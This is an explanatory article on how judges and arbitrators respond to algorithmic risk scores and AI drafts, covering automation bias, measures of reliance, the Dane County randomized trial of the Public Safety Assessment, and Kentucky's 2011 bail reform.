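# AI predictions and drafts in the hands of judges and arbitrators: how they are presented, and the risk of over-reliance

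## What judges and arbitrators are shown, and what over-reliance means

Courts in several countries now give judges a computer model's output to consider before they decide a case, and some arbitral institutions do the same for arbitrators. (Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to have one or more arbitrators settle their dispute. The arbitrators' decision, called an award, binds the parties much as a judgment would.) These systems are usually human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must review the model's output before it takes effect.

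How much that review is worth depends on how the person treats the output. A judge who signs every output without checking it contributes no judgment of her own, while one who ignores the output gets no benefit from a model that may well be better than she is at some narrow task. It is hard to find out where real judges fall between these two extremes.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, observes that most risk instruments in use rest on classical statistics, which add up a few weighted facts about the defendant. The tools that answer legal questions or draft decisions are mostly large language models, which generate text and sometimes produce a plausible statement or citation with no basis in fact (a hallucination).

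### Four forms of output

Most of what a judge or arbitrator may see takes one of four forms.

- A risk score is a number that ranks a defendant by the estimated chance of a future event. Example: the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, gives an arrested person a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, as the page for the *PSA Scoring App* explains.
- A recommended decision names a course of action. Example: "release on recognizance", meaning release on a promise to return, which Fresno County in California attaches to low scores on that tool.
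- An answer to a legal question deals with one issue and leaves the outcome open. Example: judges in Colombia have consulted ChatGPT while deciding cases, as Sivri (2025), in *AI-Assisted Judging*, a master's thesis, recounts.
- A full draft decision comes with reasons and, where money is at stake, an amount. Example: the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues.

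Even with an accurate risk score, a judge must still decide how much risk justifies detention. Suppose a model correctly puts a defendant's chance of missing a court date at 20%. Of 100 such defendants, about 20 will miss a date and 80 will appear. Detaining all 100 would prevent about 20 missed dates and jail about 80 people who would have appeared. The 20% figure doesn't determine whether that trade-off is acceptable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether 20%, 35% or 45% should count as high risk, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent charges. They treat this as a normative choice that data can't settle. Two judges could agree about every probability and still disagree about whom to release. Judges also weigh aims that forecasts don't cover, such as retribution and deterrence at sentencing.

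Someone has chosen the threshold before a judge sees a recommended decision. Fresno County reports an 89% success rate for people with the lowest score for risk of missing court, and its scheme turns scores into release levels. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide to the tool from a US pretrial-reform project, tells courts to use a locally written table to convert the scores. The judge therefore starts from the local policy and asks whether this defendant is an exception to it, perhaps because of something the tool's nine factors leave out.

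To check a legal answer, the judge has to find out whether the cited authorities exist and support it, and then apply the rule to facts the model may not have had. With a draft award, the arbitrator must check the facts, the law and the arithmetic, and must also notice what is missing, because nothing in the draft shows that an argument was left out. This is probably the hardest of the four tasks. When a decision is already finished and well written, it is easy for the arbitrator to confirm it instead of deciding the case.

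### Leaning on the machine, and away from it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the classic experiment, which Mosier and colleagues ran with pilots in 1992. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed it. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

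Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An arbitrator makes an error of commission if she adopts a draft's false finding that a builder missed a deadline, when a letter in the file extends it. She makes an error of omission if the draft leaves out the builder's best defence and she never looks for one. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the arbitrator never opens the letter, which they liken to negligence. In the strong form, she reads it and follows the draft anyway, which they regard as deference to the machine.

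On their account, automation bias requires contrary evidence within reach. An arbitrator who adopts a wrong figure that nothing in the file contradicts has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. They would also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. That exclusion is awkward for courts, where a heavy caseload is often the reason given for buying the tool.

Anchoring occurs when a figure or conclusion seen first pulls a later judgement towards it, and it doesn't require trust in the machine. A judge who thinks the software is worthless may still choose a figure closer to its number than if she had never seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring among jurors and professional judges, including one by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) on irrelevant anchors in criminal sentencing. A judge can also anchor on her own first view.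 *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives anchoring on one's first estimate as one explanation of why people give advice too little weight.

The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to discount or override algorithmic advice even when the algorithm does better than the person. It often follows a visible mistake. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost more trust in an algorithm after seeing it err than others lost in a human who made the same error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the field evidence on risk tools so far does not suggest over-reliance, although lawyers worry mostly about automation bias.

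### Right or wrong, followed or not

Automation bias and anchoring are tendencies in a person, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened in a case. A model's output can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or not, which gives four combinations. Over-reliance means following a wrong output when the person could have decided correctly without it. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output and deciding wrongly.

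| | The human follows the advice | The human rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct reliance on the model | Under-reliance, if the human's own decision is wrong |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance, if the human could have decided correctly alone | Correct self-reliance, if the human's own decision is right |

Researchers disagree about whether accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance when the person would have made the same decision without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older approach, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten followed a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues and counted only cases where the person's first decision differed from the advice. If a judge who would have wrongly detained a defendant anyway follows a recommendation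 to detain, the older approach counts that as over-reliance, even though the advice didn't change the decision.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection, that sorting advice into correct and incorrect relies on hindsight. Releasing a defendant with a 10% risk of missing court is not necessarily a bad decision, even if the defendant then disappears. Guo and Wu's team would compare how often a person follows the advice with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would follow it given the same information. This is a better definition of over-reliance in principle, but it requires knowing the odds, and courtroom studies will rarely have that information.

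### The weight of advice

Where the answer is an amount, people can follow advice part of the way. Psychologists measure this in three steps: a person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an arbitrator first estimates damages at $100,000, then sees a model's figure of $180,000 and awards $140,000. She has moved $40,000 out of a possible $80,000, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at $100,000 and 1 if she had adopted the model's figure.

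A weight of 0.5 is a little high by ordinary standards. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than a single one, so Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as rational and people who give advice the usual weight of around 0.3 as too stubborn. When the adviser's description was neutral, people moved further on subjective or uncertain questions, as many damages questions are, than on factual ones.

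An average weight can hide very different behaviour. Love and colleagues describe a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. That person's average weight is 0.3, although they never compromise between the advice and their own view. Similarly, an average of 0.3 across ten arbitrators might come from seven who disregarded the model and three who copied it, which would matter to the parties before those three.

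The ratio can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026). If the model's figure had been $102,000, and the arbitrator had reread the file and settled on $110,000, the weight would be 5, which has no sensible meaning. A weight of 0.5 doesn't show that the move was a good one, either. If the true loss was $100,000, the advice cost the losing party $40,000, and if it was $180,000, the claimant is $40,000 short.

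### Why agreement proves little

In a real court, it is easiest to count how often the judge's decision matches the recommendation. A very high rate looks like strong evidence of over-reliance. In an invented example, three judges each see a yes-or-no recommendation in 100 cases and end up agreeing with it in 90. Every case has one right answer.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
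| Would have agreed unaided | 88 | 50 | 50 |
| Would have disagreed unaided | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Switched to the recommendation | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Final agreement | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Judge A would have reached the recommended result in 88 cases without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it changed two decisions, both for the better. Judges B and C switched to the recommendation in 40 of their 50 disagreements with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of switches to the advice divided by the number of initial disagreements. It is 17% for Judge A and 80% for the other two.

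Even the switch fraction does not distinguish Judge B from Judge C. Judge B over-relied in 10 cases but had a net gain of 20 correct decisions, while Judge C over-relied in 30 and had a net loss of 20. Judge B's net gain may still matter little to the defendants in the 10 cases where B over-relied.

Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance only over the cases where human and model differ, for much the same reason. They also split the resulting loss into the part that comes from following the advice too often or too seldom and the part that comes from following it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. A judge with the first problem may need to know how accurate the model is, while a judge with the second may need a reason to look harder at each file.

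Judge A also faces some risk of over-reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. This hardly matters when the AI gives only a score, but when it gives a full draft, a judge who would have reached the same result may sign reasons she would never have written. Lawyers will then rely on those reasons in later cases.

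Real courts usually lack the first row of the table. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided once before they saw the advice and again afterwards. A judge who finds a score already in the file leaves no record of what she would have done without it. (Novices also made up the participants in 20 of the 22, so the experiments have their own distance from the courtroom.)

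### Why law is harder to measure than medicine

The last two rows of the table assume that somebody knows the right answer, which is often true in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants did prescribing tasks with computer alerts, and the researchers knew which prescriptions were wrong. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to flag a wrong prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without alerts.

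Such percentages can be computed only for questions with a known correct answer, which many legal questions lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the legal correctness of an opinion and the appropriateness of a damages award "intrinsically difficult to measure". Two competent arbitrators may award $100,000 and $180,000 for the same breach of contract without either having made an identifiable mistake. When an appeal court reverses a judge, its more authoritative opinion is some evidence that the judge erred, but it is not proof of the correct answer.

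Bail looks easier to study, because a defendant either comes back to court or does not, and this helps to explain why so much of the research concerns risk scores. But researchers never learn whether the defendants kept in jail would have returned. Records of new arrests also miss unreported crimes, and a judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have had a reason other than risk.

Some parts of legal work have checkable answers, such as whether a cited case exists or whether the items in a damages claim add up to the total. An experimenter can plant errors of this kind in a draft and count how many a judge catches. On contested questions, researchers can measure how much an AI output changed a judge's answer, but they may disagree about whether the change was justified.

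## A randomized trial of risk scores: the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

When a judge has seen a risk score, ordinary court records don't show what the judge would have decided without it. A randomized trial can estimate this on average, because chance determines which cases come with a score and the cases without one serve as a comparison. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe it is the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

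### What the judge received

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, the arrested person appears before a commissioner, a judicial officer whom most papers on the trial call the judge. The judge chooses between a signature bond, the local name for release on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to leave jail. This choice doesn't fully determine who leaves jail. Some people pay the bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority, such as an immigration agency, has asked the jail to hold them.

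The PSA has nine inputs. Age is the only demographic one, and race and gender are not used. The others concern the current case and the person's record. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) lists prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, a prior sentence to incarceration, and missed court dates, which are counted separately for the past two years and for earlier years. Each input has a fixed weight. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for relating a set of facts to the odds of a yes-or-no event, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

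The tool produces three results:

- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court;
- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of new criminal activity;
- a flag, either 0 or 1, for an elevated risk of new violent crime.

A fixed formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with the type of charge and with local policy, including the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. It produces one of four recommendations: a signature bond, a modest cash bond, a moderate cash bond, or a cash bond with maximum conditions. Some of these levels had few cases, so the researchers merged the four into two, signature bond and cash bail.

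The judge received all of this as a printout, together with the criminal history and age behind the scores, and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The prosecution and the defence received the printout too, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The trial therefore tested the effect of giving the scores to both sides as well as the judge. Where the printout changed a decision, the reason may have been that a lawyer used it in argument.

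The judge also had information that the tool lacked. Every file contained a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the community, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record.

### How the trial assigned cases

A court clerk numbered the cases in order as they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The researchers therefore know what the PSA recommended even in cases where the judge did not see it. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so a prosecutor could not steer a case into either group.

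The trial measured missed court dates, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity over two years. The academic papers use interim data from the first 12 months of assignment, with 12 months of follow-up, and include only each person's first arrest in that period. That leaves 1,891 cases, around 40% of those enrolled. The judge had the printout in 948 of them and decided the other 943 without it.

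In the 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the tool's recommendations with the judge's decisions in both groups.

| | Judge had no printout (943 cases) | Judge had the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
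| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

The paper reports that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it. This figure measures how often two separate opinions differed, so it is not a rate of overrides. When the judge did see the recommendation, the two disagreed in 24.5% of cases.

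The printout raised agreement from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval roughly 2 to 10 points). This was a net reduction of about a fifth in disagreements. Most of the agreement in cases with a printout would have occurred without it.

The judge happened to give signature bonds in 705 cases in each group, and Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little effect on the average severity of decisions. But the table shows that both kinds of disagreement were rarer with the printout, which suggests that it led the judge towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, in roughly equal numbers. In both groups, the tool was harsher than the judge in most disagreements.

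### The outcome nobody sees

More agreement is an improvement only if the decisions got better. In the journal version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) define a mistake by what the person would do after receiving a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond and the person reoffends, the decision is a false negative. If the judge sets cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond, it is a false positive. (Reoffending here means a new arrest. The researchers ran the same analysis for missed court dates and for violent crime.)

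Researchers can count false negatives, because the records show which people with signature bonds reoffended, but they can't count false positives, because the records don't show whether people given cash bail would have reoffended on a signature bond. They also can't assume that the two groups are alike, because the judge presumably set cash bail for people who looked riskier, partly because of facts missing from the data. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

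Randomization gets around part of it. The argument has five steps.

1. In each group, some share of people would not reoffend if they received a signature bond. Call this share Q.
2. Everyone in Q received either a signature bond, which was a correct release, or cash bail, which was a false positive. So Q = correct releases + false positives.
3. The researchers can see the correct releases. They can't see Q or the false positives.
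4. Case numbers decided who went into which group, so Q is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Therefore correct releases with the printout + false positives with the printout = correct releases without it + false positives without it.
5. Rearranging gives: false positives with the printout − false positives without it = correct releases without the printout − correct releases with it.

Both terms on the right of the last line are visible, and the unknown Q has dropped out. Put simply, every correct release that the printout adds is a false positive that it removes. (One line of the journal article has the right-hand terms in the opposite order. The theorem that follows it, like the preprint, agrees with the version above.)

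The following numbers are invented. Each group has 1,000 people.

| Invented numbers | Without printout | With printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, reoffended (false negatives) | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Signature bond, did not reoffend (correct releases) | 550 | 560 | +10 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |
| False positives, if 700 people would not reoffend | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| False positives, if 600 people would not reoffend | 50 | 40 | −10 |

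The first three rows are what a researcher would see. The last two use different guesses about the hidden total, and the change is −10 under both. The printout has therefore prevented 20 false negatives and 10 false positives, or 30 mistakes per 1,000 people. The number of false positives in the group without the printout remains unknown. It could be anywhere from 10 to 250, because the hidden total must lie between 560 and 800.

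The argument requires that the printout affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant about a bad score, and hearing it made the defendant more likely to disappear, Q would differ between the groups. According to Clark-Bernhardt's memo, defendants learned in custody that they were part of the study, and defence lawyers had the printouts, so some defendants may have known that the judge had a score. Imai and colleagues think an arrested person would hardly care, which seems plausible.

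### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

The derivation allows one exact comparison, apart from sampling error, between the judge with the printout and the judge without it. On new offences, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes. The results were similar when they looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge clearly better at choosing when to depart from it.

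Imai and colleagues published counts that allow a rough check. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people received a signature bond and reoffended, and 494 received one and did not. With the printout, the numbers were 202 and 503 out of 948. False negatives therefore fell by 1.07 percentage points and false positives by 0.67, for a total of 1.74 points fewer mistakes. The 95% interval around that total, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to about 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, and their interval may be somewhat narrower because they adjust for defendants' characteristics and use slightly updated data. But an interval anywhere near this wide can't rule out a worthwhile improvement or a real deterioration. It is therefore fair to say that the trial found no significant improvement, but too strong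 to say that the printout had no effect.

Comparing the judge with the tool acting alone is harder, because no group in the trial let the tool decide. The two can differ in accuracy only where they disagree, which happened in 284 cases in the group without the printout. In 195 of them, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the researchers can see who reoffended and therefore whether the judge or the tool was right. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so the researchers can't see whether these people would have reoffended on a signature bond. The judge was right in all 89 cases if everyone would have reoffended, and wrong in all of them if no one would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate both extremes and report the range between them, which they narrow with data from the other group. Their comparison of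 the tool alone with the judge who had the printout also gives a range, not an exact figure.

Even so, the range showed that the tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge did, overall and among men and non-white defendants. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. Relying on the tool alone would therefore have led to more unnecessary bail without clearly preventing more crime.

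Which of the two is better overall depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1, let the weight of a false positive vary, and add up the weighted mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 1,000 cases one system makes 40 more false positives than another and 60 fewer false negatives. Its weighted total is 20 lower than the other's if the two mistakes have equal weight, but 20 higher if a false positive has twice the weight.

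In the Dane County data, the unaided judge is preferable to the tool if a false positive is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and the analysis did not find the tool preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The results were ambiguous for white defendants and for female defendants. The article's claim that PSA-alone decisions "are less accurate than human decisions" is stronger than this analysis supports for new offences. Someone who regards the two errors as equally bad can't conclude from the overall figures that the judge was more accurate, only that the judge was more lenient without a clear increase in reoffending.

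Because the method works for any rule that produces a decision in every case, the researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, on the same inputs as the PSA. It too would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, in every subgroup. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since Llama 3 is now an old model and was not given the police account or anything the lawyers said.

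They then searched for the cases in which it would be best to show the judge the printout, and found a small group with high scores on both scales and the violence flag. Giving the printout only in those cases would have lowered the rate of mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never giving it.

### Why the outcomes did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the trial's final report, describes a modest but statistically significant shift towards the tool's recommendations over the full 30 months of cases. The shift was clearest among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity. With the printout, 45% of them received signature bonds, compared with 58% without it. Most of the difference was a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%.

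None of this significantly changed later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The county had hoped to improve all of these. Griffin and colleagues note that the tool did no harm and offer two explanations, which they call their current best guess.

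The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, so a judge who shifted a decision towards the PSA was relying on a weak predictor.

Bail itself may also have made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would reoffend or miss court under one bail decision but not under a stricter one, and that the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. In 1,000 cases, even a perfect tool could change the outcome for only about 50 people, and a slight shift in the judge's decisions would affect only a few of them.

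This estimate also affects how to read the accuracy results. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if they would also reoffend on bail. If the estimate is right, bail would not have prevented most of the people counted this way from reoffending. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that considering both outcomes would require stronger assumptions.

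Imai and colleagues had made such assumptions in their earlier paper. They classed people as safe cases if they would not reoffend under either decision, preventable cases if they would reoffend only when released, and risky cases if they would reoffend regardless. A helpful tool should lead the judge to be stricter with preventable cases and more lenient with safe ones. To estimate whether it did, the researchers had to assume that stricter bail never makes a person more likely to offend and that their data included everything relevant that the judge knew. The second assumption is doubtful, since the judge sometimes heard about jobs and families and the researchers did not. They also analyzed how much the results would change if that assumption failed.

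Their main finding was that the printout may have made decisions more lenient for women at every risk level and stricter for men the tool rated as risky. This would widen an existing gap between the sexes, while racial differences hardly changed. They call the evidence suggestive, which is about right, since only 400 of the 1,891 cases involved women.

### How far the result travels

The trial had very few judges, and the sources don't agree on how few. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, state that only one judge took part, and Ben-Michael and colleagues write of "the same human judge" in both groups. A progress update by the Access to Justice Lab (2018) refers to commissioners in the plural, as do Griffin and colleagues. Whatever the exact number, 1,891 cases make for a fairly precise estimate of how these particular officials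 behaved and say little about how much judges vary. A colleague down the corridor might have followed every recommendation or none. (Observational studies of overrides cover many more judges, though without random assignment.)

The tool's weakness may not be limited to Dane County. Policy Research's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested the PSA in South Dakota on 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021. The PSA predicted missed court dates poorly and new arrests fairly well, and it did better for white people than for Native American people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A tool in this range provides some information, but a judge who already knows the person's record may gain little from it.

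Results from other places can look more favourable. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that the use of money bail fell after the North Carolina county adopted the PSA, with no rise in missed court dates or new crime. But the county changed its policies and trained its judges at the same time, the study was not randomized, and Arnold Ventures funded the PSA's development.

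Raji and Liu raise a different objection, which would apply even to a trial with hundreds of judges. The derivation assumes that showing the judge a score in one case does not affect the decision in another. They argue that judges like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half of all cases might ignore it altogether to treat everyone alike, or might learn the tool's patterns and apply them to the cases without a printout. Either response would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

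They describe three ways a trial's design could change a judge's responsiveness, meaning the probability that the judge follows the tool after initially disagreeing with it.

- **Exposure.** Responsiveness rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees a score. In the simplest version, the judge ignores the tool until that share passes a threshold and always follows it afterwards.
- **Capacity.** Responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk predictions, because a judge can act on only so many warnings.
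- **Trust.** Responsiveness falls as the judge sees the tool make more mistakes.

If the exposure threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases would find no effect. A county that relied on this finding and introduced the tool in every case would then see its judges follow every recommendation. The other two mechanisms have the opposite effect, because a judge who sees the score in every case also sees more warnings and more mistakes, and so follows the tool less than during the trial. The objection therefore makes the Dane County result less certain, but doesn't show whether it is too low or too high.

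Raji and Liu support the mechanisms with research from psychology and medicine, such as studies of clinicians who stop responding to frequent alarms. They also use the Dane County data to simulate other designs. These simulations can show how large the distortion would be if judges behaved as modeled, but testing whether they do would require evidence from real courts. One suitable trial would randomly assign judges to see scores in, say, a quarter, half or all of their cases, and then randomly choose which cases. That would take many judges, which Dane County didn't have.

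The trial's researchers do not appear to have answered the criticism directly. Their 2025 article does state the assumption that one case has no influence on another. To make it more credible, they kept only first arrests, and they cite evidence in the appendix of Imai and colleagues' paper that is consistent with it. Keeping only first arrests ensures that no defendant appears twice, but the judge could still carry a habit from one defendant to the next, which is Raji and Liu's concern. No test within the trial could fully settle whether this happened, because the judge saw the score in about half of the cases throughout.

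The county later changed that share. According to Clark-Bernhardt's memo, from 3 January 2020 the court was to receive the printout for every eligible defendant in custody. Comparing agreement with the tool before and after that date would be a natural test of the exposure mechanism, although the pandemic disrupted courts and jails within weeks of the change.

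## When judges override the recommendation: evidence from the United States and China

In Dane County, the judge could ignore the printout without saying why, and disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases. In other courts, a judge who departs from the recommendation may have to give a reason, or software may flag the departure, sometimes to a supervisor. There is fairly good evidence that such rules change decisions, but it is much harder to tell whether the changed decisions are better.

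### Kentucky's presumption of release

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants' risk since 1976. By 2011 the tool was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A court officer interviewed the arrested person, answered the questions and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail, the officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged incident, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could choose whether to mention the risk level, but never told the judge the points.

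A state law, House Bill 463, changed this on June 8, 2011. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the law made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call without changing how risk was calculated. It also recommended that people at low or moderate risk be released without posting money, which Albright calls lenient bail. This was in effect a presumption of release, and a judge who wanted to require money from such a person had to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for people at high risk.

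Following the presumption would have meant a large change in practice. About 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate groups, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. It instead did so for scores below 14, a cutoff that did not follow from the checklist itself.

In a 2018 study of the reform, law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after it took effect, with a larger increase among people at low or moderate risk, The Intercept (2020) reports. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. She also found that the number of people who left jail rose only slightly,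 presumably because many people whose release terms became easier would have paid their bail anyway. Missed court dates and new offences also increased.

Kentucky judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Stevenson, however, found no effect of the reform on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for trends that differed by region within the state. Both findings can be true because a gap in bail terms need not produce an equal gap in who stays in jail.

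### Separating the recommendation from the score

Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level before the law, which makes the state unusually useful for research. Most places introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which of them changed the decisions. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. The sample leaves out minor offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because otherwise the mix of defendants would also have changed.

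The simpler of Albright's two comparisons compares the change in lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. By this measure, the duty to say a few words on the phone raised lenient bail in the first group by 15 percentage points relative to the second, from a starting level of 31%, an increase of about half. Judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended against it.

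The increase was 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. But it could still combine two effects, because the law also required officers to mention risk levels that some had previously left out. To address this, Albright made a second comparison, between people just below a dividing line and people just above it. The gap in the table is how much more often those just below the line received lenient bail.

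| Dividing line | What the judge hears differently across the line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 | "Moderate" or "high" risk and, after the law, a recommendation or none | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 | "Low" or "moderate" risk only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The calculation goes as follows.

1. At the upper line, the gap grew by 6.2 points when the recommendation arrived. Subtracting the earlier gap removes whatever already separated the two sides, including the fact that people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction.
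2. Some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who heard the risk level for the first time. The lower line shows how common this was, since only the label changes there. If the label has the same pull whenever a judge hears it, judges had been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).
3. At the upper line, the label can therefore account for a gap of at most about 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). Judges newly heard it in 20% of cases, so it can explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points.
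4. The recommendation itself accounts for the rest, between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of people just above the line received lenient bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30–40%.

The range understates the uncertainty because it covers uncertainty about the label but not sampling error. The earlier gaps are noisy because the period before the law lasted less than three months. The calculation also assumes that judges had used the risk level equally often at both lines.

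A cruder check is perhaps more convincing. Albright looked only at people arrested for misdemeanors who had a score of 0, meaning no earlier convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factor. Telling a judge that such a person is low risk adds almost no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, so new information about risk did not cause the change.

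### The unequal cost of following and departing

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. In the model behind it, a judge who sets money bail may pay a price for keeping someone in jail, and a judge who sets lenient bail may pay a price if the person misses court or commits a crime. The second price is mostly reputational, because the decision then looks like a mistake. The judge requires money when

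chance of detention under money bail × cost of detention < chance of misconduct under lenient bail × cost of misconduct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that money bail would keep a defendant in jail half of the time and that the judge rates the harm of detention at 10. The expected harm of requiring money bail is then 5. If the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge rates the harm of being blamed for it at 40, the expected harm of lenient bail is 8, so the judge requires money. Now suppose the state recommends lenient bail, and the judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. If that halves the harm of blame to 20, the expected harm of lenient bail falls to 4 and the judge chooses it. The defendant's risk is still 20%, but the highest risk the judge will tolerate has risen from 12.5% to 25%.

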